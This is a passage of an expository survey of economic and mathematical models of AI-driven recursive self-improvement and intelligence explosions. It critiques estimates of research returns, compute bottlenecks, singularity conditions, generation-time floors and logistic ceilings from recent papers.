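Ho and Whitfill therefore also look at inputs inside AI companies. In continuous growth rates, software efficiency rises by about 110% a year, staff by 85% and computing power by 130%. These figures give very different answers depending on how a modeller treats the computing:

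- Counting only staff as research effort gives r = 110/85, or 1.3.
- Counting computing as well, at two thirds of research spending, raises the growth of research effort to 115% a year and lowers r to 0.96. This is the return to expanding staff and computing together.
- If computing is fixed and only the number of researchers grows, doubling them raises research effort by just 26%. The return is then a third of 0.96, or 0.32.

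The three treatments give estimates close to those in the three rows of the table above, so the same data can support any of the table's conclusions. If the inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, the last treatment is the relevant one for a software loop on fixed chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but the historical data already include this effect, so it should not be counted again as relaxing the limit from fixed chips.

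### When experiments need computing power

A new idea for training AI is worth little until somebody has tested it, and testing takes chips. If a model combines researchers and computing in a Cobb-Douglas function, research effort can rise without limit as AI researchers multiply, even if the amount of computing is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is below 1, a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on research effort.

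*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case with an elasticity of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The ceiling formula for the CES function gives nearly the same figure, 2^5 = 32, when researchers and computing start with equal shares of research spending. If researchers start with only a third, the ceiling falls to 7.6. A 30-fold speedup would let a company make a year's progress in twelve days at first, but diminishing returns would slow progress again once research effort stopped rising.

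Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded when computing became cheaper relative to researchers, which should show how easily one can replace the other. When they count all research computing, the elasticity is 2.58, so there is no ceiling. When they count only experiments as large as the leading models of the day, it is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more computing.

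The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, a company with a fixed number of chips can test many ideas. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, more efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the models by the same proportion. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve this, though they acknowledge that some methods may work only at large scale.

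Experiments inside AI companies could settle much of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether AI already speeds up research enough

The r > 1 test assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September paper, ask whether AI at its present level already adds enough to research for AI progress to keep accelerating. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up while inputs from outside the loop, such as people and training computing, stay fixed. This requires that

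(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Epoch's data imply that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

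With these values, the condition holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points double research effort, so the condition holds if doubling software efficiency at least doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to see how far AI falls short of the threshold of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

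The fourfold gain is self-reported and very probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the engineers' work, and research needs computing as well. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only 59%, or 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) argues that earlier work underestimated software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite its estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is 2.1 rather than 1, and the threshold drops to about 7%. The reported 9% would exceed that threshold, but the 3% would not. The finding that current loops fall short is therefore reasonable but uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and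 expect each further point of capability to help research more than the last.

Even a loop that passes the test may pass it only briefly. Suppose that training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, however good AI gets at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models faster to run, and less in designing new architectures.

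### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

In an October paper, Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher. He divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks. He assumes that the tasks complement one another and that the number of people and the computing available to run AI researchers stay fixed.

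If only efficiency improves, AI races through its own tasks and then waits for people to finish theirs, which is Baumol's cost disease again. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same amount of computing has to cover all of them and total research effort soon stops rising. Acceleration that lasts requires both of the following ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν/g_R

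capability return = g_α/((1−ε)g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort and ε is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. g_α is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. (Tadepalli writes σ for ε, and his α is the share of research tasks that AI can do.)

Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 92% a year and the growth of research effort at 86%, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he estimates the capability return from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks,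 he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With ε = 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

He then draws the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the result that efficiency has the lower return, which holds in 80% of draws.

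The weak point of the efficiency estimate is its 92% growth rate, a weighted average of four estimates that, used alone, would give returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The first is based on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on science questions, and the last includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else would. His model leaves out computing for experiments. If research effort includes it, that effort grows by 115% a year and the efficiency return falls to 0.8.

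The estimate of the capability return is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli bases his fit of long-task lengths on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Fitting all tasks of more than an hour instead lowers the return to 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of ε, and if ε is zero, the bottom of his range, the return falls from 1.4 to 0.5.

### The calculation of a tenfold speed-up

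In a September paper, Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion because preliminary evidence suggests that one is possible. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Samuel Hammond, who criticised models of explosive growth in 2023.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates across areas gives λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. After full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

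The timing depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of new ideas, whereas λ normally represents duplicated work, which would make the flow less than double. With the same r and λ = 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. With λ = 0.3, the low value in Epoch AI's work on parallel research, it takes six years. Training time is also an obstacle, since the ninth doubling would take only two weeks, while large training runs currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues reply that companies can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, but they don't know how far this can go.

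They say the speed-up depends on r staying at its current value and on no other bottleneck appearing. Diminishing returns are the obstacle they think the evidence answers best. They call the evidence on computing mixed, find only indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks, and have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training. They also accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI does not yet add enough to research to reach the threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it.

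### How an estimate of r goes wrong

A common error is to credit researchers with gains that came from growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability C depends on software A and training computing T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both double, capability quadruples. An analyst who divides capability by computing would conclude that software has doubled what each unit of computing achieves. But doubling A alone, starting from A = T, would not have raised capability at all. Real progress may partly resemble this. One study of software progress between 2012 and 2023 accounts for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency, of which only a factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale. However, companies may have found so many methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and with a fixed number of chips they would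 look for different methods.

Estimates can also miss growth in research inputs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing out of their figure for the growth of research effort because they do not know what it costs. If it made up 5% of research spending, research effort would have been growing by about 150% a year during those months instead of 110%. If software progress had continued at its earlier pace, the return would be 0.73 instead of 1.

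Extrapolation causes a different kind of error. Economists have tested the research equation on fields that grew by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether λ and φ would stay constant with millions of AI researchers. Returns must also fall eventually, as software approaches physical limits. The tenfold speed-up needs an efficiency gain of about 360 times, far below the limit assumed in Forethought's simulations, which allow gains of between a million and 10^16 times after full automation. But the forecast still depends on r staying above 1 for much longer than anyone has observed.

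The estimate of r also depends on how progress is measured. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the numbers of AI papers and patents double every ten years, while indices of benchmark performance double every 2.5 to 3 years. Dividing each growth rate by the same growth in research effort gives an r three to four times as high for the benchmarks. The benchmarks may well be the better measure of AI's ability to do AI research, but neither measures economic output.

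Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. A loop can accelerate narrow capabilities while the economy hardly changes. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An r of 1.2 for software is based on the computing needed to reach a given score, whereas the r of 0.32 for general research is based on TFP. Replacing 0.32 with 1.2 in the running example, with research fully automated, raises the loop gain from 0.54 to 2 and produces a singularity, without any evidence that research in farming or medicine has become more productive.

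## Checking whether a singularity comes from the equation or the economy

A loop gain above 1 makes a model's output infinite at a finite date, which is impossible in a real economy. This makes the model incoherent in only one of several senses of the word.

### What it means for a growth model to be coherent

Models with a singularity are mathematically coherent, in the sense that their equations do not contradict one another. For example, if dX/dt = X² and X starts at 1, the solution X = 1/(1−t) satisfies the equation at every moment before t = 1. The solution ends there, and the equation does not determine what happens afterwards.

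Coherence can also mean that an economy could follow the path for ever. No economy could follow a path to infinite output, but physics also rules out endless exponential growth, as Trammell and Korinek note. In the 2025 revision of their survey, they put human energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the earth's surface. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match that sunlight in about three centuries. Rejecting a model because its path cannot last for ever would therefore mean rejecting the standard model of steady growth too.

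Most modellers claim only that their equations describe an economy for a limited time. That claim can hold even if the equations eventually predict infinite output, provided the model stays accurate for long enough to matter. With a growth exponent of 1.5, growth rises from 3% to 30% while output rises 100-fold. If the economy could grow 100-fold before land, energy or something else held it back, the model would be useful over that whole range. Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to bring a substantial period of acceleration. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and growth would start to slow only once that share was much higher.

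### Two types of growth explosion

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of unbounded acceleration. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The economy with AI workers and steadily rising productivity has a Type I explosion, while a loop gain above 1 gives a Type II. In the revised survey, they refer instead to double-exponential and hyperbolic growth, which are the usual examples of the two types but not the only ones. For example, if the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, the explosion is Type I, but growth is slower than double-exponential.

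The two types can look the same for decades. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.5, the growth rate doubles from 3% to 6% in 33 years, and the singularity comes in year 67. An economy whose growth rate doubles every 33 years looks much the same at first, but in year 67 it is growing at 12% a year, and it never reaches a singularity.

An infinity in a model may mean that the model is wrong, or it may only mark the point where the model stops applying. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, took the second view of his own equations, remarking that infinities in science usually show that the equations break down as the infinity approaches. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important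 transition or change of regime", and concludes that a model with a singularity can still predict when the change will come.

A growth model that predicts a singularity can't apply past the date of the singularity, and it may fail long before then. How long it stays usable depends on the assumption that produces the infinity. If that assumption is reasonable until output has grown 100-fold, the model is usable up to that point. If the assumption is already false at 10% growth, the model is wrong about most of the acceleration. Modelers can test how far the model holds by changing its assumptions and seeing what happens to the result.

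### The blow-up integral

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, does this for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Here A stands for AI capability rather than the economy's stock of ideas. Instead of assuming that progress depends on a power of A, Ord allows any positive function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times, from the present level A0 all the way to infinity, gives

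t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

The model has a singularity, at t*, exactly when the integral is finite. With f(A) = kA^p and p above 1, the integral equals 1/((p−1)g0), the formula used earlier for the blow-up date.

Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral that gives the time for A to reach infinity is infinite. Log A doubles every 0.69 units of time, so A takes that long to go from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million. Only a finite number of these steps fit before any given date. With dA/dt = A², by contrast, A doubles infinitely many times in a finite time.

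Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. He considers this a narrow case, since duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily slow growth further.

Even so, the choice of function can decide a forecast. Kendiukhov's worked example measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months. AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, catches up after ten years and replaces the human engineers. From then on, its capability A follows dA/dt = kA² and becomes infinite 2.2 years later. He points out that there is no singularity if progress depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. If both versions have the same growth rate when AI takes over, capability in the logarithmic version is only three times the human level on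 the date it becomes infinite in the original. No data from before the takeover could show which version is right.

A singularity also doesn't imply faster growth over the range that matters. The equation dA/dt = A log A has no singularity, but it gives faster growth than dA/dt = A^1.1, which has one, for every A between about 3 and 3 quadrillion.

### Feedback loops take time

Differential equations like these assume that every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of making chips.

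Suppose the generation time is always one year and each loop adds A² to capability, A. Starting from 1, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3.3 million. The differential equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting value, reaches infinity after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2.

If the generation time is fixed, no function f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of loops fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if capability grows continuously but responds to its own level after a fixed delay. In the example, the doubling time keeps falling because each loop achieves more, but there is still no singularity because every loop takes a year.

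A singularity is possible if the loops get shorter. Ord proves that there is one if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. (Ord calls this the Zeno condition.)
- Capability passes every finite level if the loops continue for long enough.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero too slowly for their sum to be finite. If loop n takes 1/n^1.01 instead, the sum is finite, at about 100.6. A singularity in finite time requires a finite sum, however much capability increases in each loop.

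The theorem concerns infinitely many loops, so we can learn little from it about any realistic period, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, loop n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 10^619 in just over two years. In the other, loop n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This has a singularity after about 101 years. One year before it, A has gained only about 460, and each loop takes 10^−202 years, which is too short to be physically meaningful. The first model should worry a forecaster far more, even though it has no singularity.

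### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ord illustrates shrinking generation times with an idea he credits to Solomonoff. Computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips. Once AI researchers take over, each doubling of computing speed makes them twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, which adds up to 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

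Solomonoff's own paper uses different equations, in which spending on AI enlarges the community of computer scientists, and a larger community makes computing costs fall faster. Capability becomes infinite in anywhere from under five years to more than 21, depending on spending. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and predicted that the community's capacity would grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years.

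The series of halving times assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. With the estimated return of 5 for chip research, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, and the singularity would come after 4.7 years instead of 4. A minimum generation time would matter much more than these diminishing returns, for example if no loop could take less than 0.25 years, roughly the length of a large training run today.

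| Doublings completed | Computing speed, as a multiple of the start | Year reached with no floor | Year reached with a floor of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Two minutes before year 4 | 7.75 |

The paths are identical until year 3.75. After that, the floor allows four doublings a year, so computing speed grows 16-fold every year. This growth is exponential, so there is no singularity. But speed still reaches a million times its starting level less than four years later than it would without the floor.

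Growth becomes exponential here because each loop doubles speed. If each loop instead added a fixed amount of speed, growth at the floor would be linear. If each loop brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would keep accelerating even with a floor. Ord finds constant percentage gains quite plausible. He expects growth to rise from the pace of human research to a much faster exponential, then level off as capability nears some ceiling.

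The theorem doesn't prove that generation times have a floor. Ord argues that they are very unlikely to approach zero, because loops that take seconds improve only a small part of an AI system and would soon run out of improvements. This is a judgement, though a convincing one, and it applies even more strongly to a whole economy, where the loop includes building factories and power stations. The length of the shortest possible loop is much less certain. With a floor of one year, computing speed would only double each year and would take until year 21 to grow a million-fold.

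### What the growing quantity measures

A singularity may also come from the units in which a model measures progress. Ord shows that AI capability has no natural scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength. A program whose rating rises by the same number of points each year therefore improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of winning, and neither description is more correct.

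Taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. But it can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth. For instance, if dA/dt = A log A, then log A grows exponentially.

Other changes of scale can remove the singularity itself. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and this failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Reliability rises steadily from 90% to 100% over ten months, but the average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack abilities that the tests leave out.

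Rescaling ideas also changes the parameters of a growth model. Measuring ideas by A² instead of A doubles the research return r and halves σ, the effect of ideas on output. The loop gain depends on their product, so it stays the same as long as both parameters come from the same measure. Putting the software return of 1.2 into the running example, where σ is 1 for the whole economy, mixes two different measures.

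Real GDP does have a scale, because statisticians use prices to add up different goods. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of computing and 100 haircuts, each priced at $1. Computing then doubles every year for four years, while haircuts stay at 100. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, each doubling cuts the price of computing relative to haircuts by three quarters. Measured at the original prices, GDP rises 8.5-fold, from $200 to $1,700.

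However, American statisticians update the prices every year. They calculate growth once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and take a geometric average. By this method the economy grows by 34% in the first year, then by 22%, 13% and 7%. After four years there is 16 times as much computing, but GDP has not quite doubled, because computing's share of spending has fallen from 50% to 6%. Even if computing output then became infinite, GDP would rise only slightly further.

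This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it does not affect every good that becomes plentiful. Trammell and Korinek point out that people came to spend a smaller share of their income on food but a larger share on factory goods, which easily replaced handmade ones. A singularity in the output of AI-made goods would therefore carry over to GDP if those goods could replace most other things people buy. Many growth models treat all output as a single good, which leaves out shifts in spending between goods. A modeller who uses one should explain why the fast-growing goods would keep their share of spending.

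### Checks to run on any model

The first check is to change the functional form by replacing X^p with X log X, with constants chosen to keep today's growth rate, and the speed at which it is rising, the same. With p = 1.5 and growth of 3% today, the original equation reaches 30% growth after 60 years, and the replacement reaches it after about 154. Both equations fit the present equally well, so a forecast that moves by almost a century depends mainly on which one is chosen.

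Suppose instead that the growth of output depends on its level one year earlier, again starting from 3% growth with p = 1.5. The singularity disappears, but growth still reaches 30% after about 67 years, only seven years later than before. A one-year delay matters little while growth is slow, but more once output changes a lot within a year. Instant feedback is therefore necessary for infinite output in this model, but not for explosive growth.

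The last check is to set a floor on the duration of the loop, based on how long it takes to train a model, build a chip factory or complete whatever step is slowest to speed up, and then rerun the model with half and twice that floor. In Solomonoff's example, floors of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 years lead to growth of 256-fold, 16-fold and 4-fold a year. Because the results differ so much, a paper should give more space to the evidence for the floor than to the date of the singularity.

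## Adding a ceiling: logistic growth models and their AGI extensions

A floor on the length of a feedback loop rules out infinite output, but the economy can still grow past any level if it has enough time. A ceiling on output is a stronger brake. Modellers usually represent it with the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century to describe populations:

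dY/dt = qY(1 − Y/M)

Here Y is output, M is the ceiling (ecologists call it the carrying capacity), and q is the growth rate the economy would have without a ceiling.

### Plain logistic growth slows from the start

Dividing the logistic equation by output Y gives a growth rate of q(1 − Y/M), where M is the ceiling, so growth slows as output rises. With q at 5%, growth is 4.95% when output is at 1% of the ceiling, 4.5% at 10%, 2.5% at 50% and 0.5% at 90%.

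The first half of the S-shaped curve can look like acceleration because the amount the economy adds each year rises until output reaches M/2. Annual additions also rise under exponential growth. The percentage growth rate always falls in the logistic model, so plain logistic growth is never super-exponential. Its growth exponent, measured at each point on the curve, starts just below 1, reaches zero at the midpoint and is negative after that.

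The ratio of output to the room left below the ceiling, Y/(M−Y), grows exponentially at the rate q, so logistic paths are easy to calculate. At q = 5%, output takes 92 years to go from 1% to 50% of the ceiling, and another 92 to go from 50% to 99%.

No standard model seems to add AGI to this equation. Models of AI and growth mostly limit growth through bottleneck tasks or scarce resources. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) uses frictions such as technological lock-in and the cost of generating and validating knowledge. *The 𝜅-logistic growth model. Qualitative and quantitative dynamics* (Baldi, Mammana and Michetti, 2024) uses "logistic" to describe an S-shaped production function, not the path of output over time.

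A modeller can nevertheless add AGI to a logistic model in several places, and the choice determines whether growth can accelerate.

| What AGI changes | Can the growth rate keep rising? | Limit on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling M, with q fixed | No, it jumps and then falls again | q |
| The ceiling M, with q rising in proportion | Yes, if technology keeps raising M | None |
| Feedback from output to growth | Until output reaches a fixed fraction of M | Depends on M and the feedback |
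| How much past output raises the ceiling | No, growth comes in steps | q |
| The number of logistic waves | Only while a faster wave takes over | q of the fastest wave |
| The share of tasks automated | While the share rises | Depends on the tasks left to people |
| The ceilings on capital and labour | No | q for output |

### Raising the ceiling

Suppose q is 5% and output is at 60% of the ceiling, so the economy grows by 2% a year. AGI then raises the ceiling tenfold. Output is now at 6% of the ceiling, and growth jumps to 4.7%. However far AGI raises the ceiling, growth cannot exceed 5%, and it starts to slow again as soon as output rises.

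Many authors write the logistic equation in another form:

dY/dt = aY(M − Y)

If a = q/M and M is fixed, the two forms are identical, so growth in the example is again 2%. But if M increases tenfold while a stays the same, growth rises to 47%.

The difference comes from what the modeller holds constant. The first form holds q constant, so the economy's maximum proportional growth rate stays the same when the ceiling rises. This makes sense if building a factory takes just as long when resources are plentiful. The second form holds a constant, so the maximum rate, aM, rises tenfold along with the ceiling. The modeller has then implicitly assumed that AGI makes the economy reproduce itself ten times as fast. Both forms fit data from before AGI equally well, so that data cannot show which is right. It is safer to use the first form and to choose q and M separately, with a reason for each.

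The same choice decides whether a well-known model of population and technology has a singularity. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, describes the model, which comes from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

A larger population N makes technology T improve faster, and better technology raises the population ceiling, bT. Heylighen reports that together the equations produce hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

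The result follows because the ratio of population to its ceiling settles at a/(a+c). Substituting this ratio into the first equation gives dN/dt = cN², which is the growth equation with an exponent of 2. The singularity therefore comes after 1/g0 years, or 50 years if population is growing by 2% a year.

Replacing the first equation with dN/dt = qN(1 − N/(bT)) removes the singularity, because population can then grow no faster than q, however high the ceiling. Technology never becomes infinite, but it still accelerates because its growth rate is proportional to population, which eventually grows exponentially. Heylighen attributes the hyperbolic growth to the positive feedback between population and technology, but both versions have that feedback, so it is not sufficient by itself to produce hyperbolic growth.

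Biology sets q for human populations, since people can have only so many children, whereas q for AI workers depends on how quickly an economy can build chips, power stations and data centres. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also links population to a ceiling that people raise, and attributes faster-than-exponential population growth during the Industrial Revolution to this feedback. Anyone applying such a model to AGI should first check which of the two forms it uses.

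### Feedback under a fixed ceiling

AGI can also make growth depend on the size of the economy while the ceiling stays where it is:

dY/dt = qY^(1+h)(1 − Y/M)

Far below the ceiling, this is the growth equation with an exponent of 1+h. The growth rate is qY^h(1 − Y/M). A rise in output increases the first factor through feedback and lowers the second by using up room. The two effects balance, and growth peaks, at

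Y = Mh/(1+h)

With h = 0.5, growth peaks when output is a third of the ceiling. The table uses this value of h and a current growth rate of 3%.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's output | Growth after 30 years | Peak growth | Years until the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 33 |
| 100 | 5.3% | 12% | 58 |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 37% | 64 |
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 115% | 66 |

All four economies grow super-exponentially at first, but none has a singularity. With a ceiling at ten times today's output, acceleration adds only about one percentage point to growth. With a ceiling at 1,000 times today's output, growth exceeds 30% a year for only about four and a half years, as output rises from about 130 to 590 times today's level.

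Reversing the table's calculation gives the ceiling needed for growth to reach 30%. This ceiling is about 39 times today's output with h = 1, about 675 times with h = 0.5, and 1.5 million times with h = 0.2. An h of 0.2 matches the running example's growth exponent of 1.20 when capital does all goods and research tasks. The ceiling can be lower if growth starts faster. If AI workers had already raised growth to 10%, a ceiling of about 3,600 times current output would be enough at h = 0.2.

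Peak growth also depends on the functional form of the ceiling. The factor 1 − Y/M slows growth long before output reaches M. The factor 1 − (Y/M)^4 might better represent a limit that has little effect until output is close to it. With a ceiling at 1,000 times today's output and h = 0.5, this change raises peak growth from 37% to 64%. There is no economic reason to prefer the simpler factor, so a modeller should try both.

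### A ceiling that depends on past output

Roads, schools and power grids take years to make a larger economy possible, and damage to the environment may take years to make a smaller one necessary. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, therefore let the ceiling depend on output at an earlier date. AI does not appear in their paper, but AGI could change either of the parameters they add. Their main case is

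dY/dt = qY(1 − Y/M), where M = a + b × (output τ years ago)

The constant a is the natural ceiling, and b is the amount each unit of past output adds to the ceiling, or takes from it if b is negative. When the ceiling starts out positive, the path depends on b and the delay τ.

| b | Delay τ | Path of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Any | Rises in steps without limit, exponentially on average |
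| Between 0 and 1 | Any | Moves in steps to a fixed level, a/(1−b) |
| Between −1 and 0 | Any | Jumps up and down, then settles at that level |
| Below −1 | Below a critical value | Oscillates, then settles |
| Below −1 | At the critical value | Oscillates for ever |
| Below −1 | Above the critical value | Swings more and more widely, then collapses to zero |

The steps appear when the delay is long compared with 1/q. Output rises to its current ceiling and stays there until the delayed effect of its earlier rise lifts the ceiling again. In the collapsing case, the critical delay is 24 years for b = −2 and q = 5%, so the economy survives if the damage to its ceiling takes effect within 24 years and collapses if it takes longer.

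When b is above 1, average growth g eventually satisfies g = q(1 − e^(gτ)/b). If q is 20% a year, b is 2 and the delay τ is 40 years, output roughly doubles every 45 years, an average of 1.5% a year. Average growth rises to 6.5% if AGI raises b to 20, or to 6.8% if AGI instead cuts the delay to four years. Neither change can take growth above 20%, because the equation holds q fixed.

Yukalov and colleagues find singularities only where the braking term has changed sign. The sign changes if past destruction has made the ceiling negative, which has no obvious economic meaning, or if cooperation between people outweighs competition. With cooperation, the equation becomes dY/dt = qY(1 + Y/M), and output becomes infinite after ln(1 + M/Y)/q years, as long as the delay is at least that long. With M at twice current output and q = 3%, that takes 37 years. M is no longer a ceiling, since a larger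 M weakens the acceleration. With a positive b, a shorter delay postpones the singularity, and a short enough delay leaves only exponential growth.

### Several logistic waves

Technologies often mature one after another, so a modeller may add up several logistic curves. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) do this for the history of AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*. Their main data set, from Our World in Data, gives the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They compare several curves by R², the share of variation a curve accounts for, and by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models.

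| Curve | R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three logistic curves | 0.9996 | 168.55 |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 168.88 |
| Single logistic curve | 0.9847 | 371.08 |
| Exponential | 0.9452 | 443.68 |

In the best fit, the current wave has a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, a q of 23% a year and a midpoint in mid-2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that the wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Counts of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 give similar dates.

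The fit supports much less than this. The AIC difference of 0.33 between the best curve and the runner-up, the log-periodic power law, is too small to prefer one to the other. Researchers use the log-periodic power law to model growth that accelerates towards a critical date, so the data fit a plateau and an approaching break about equally well. The midpoint also lies after the last observation, so the data used to estimate the ceiling cover less than half of the wave. The count also gives a slightly better chatbot the same weight as an AGI, because each is one system.

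The condition about breakthroughs matters most, because AGI might well be a fourth wave, and we can't tell from a sum of three curves whether a fourth will come.

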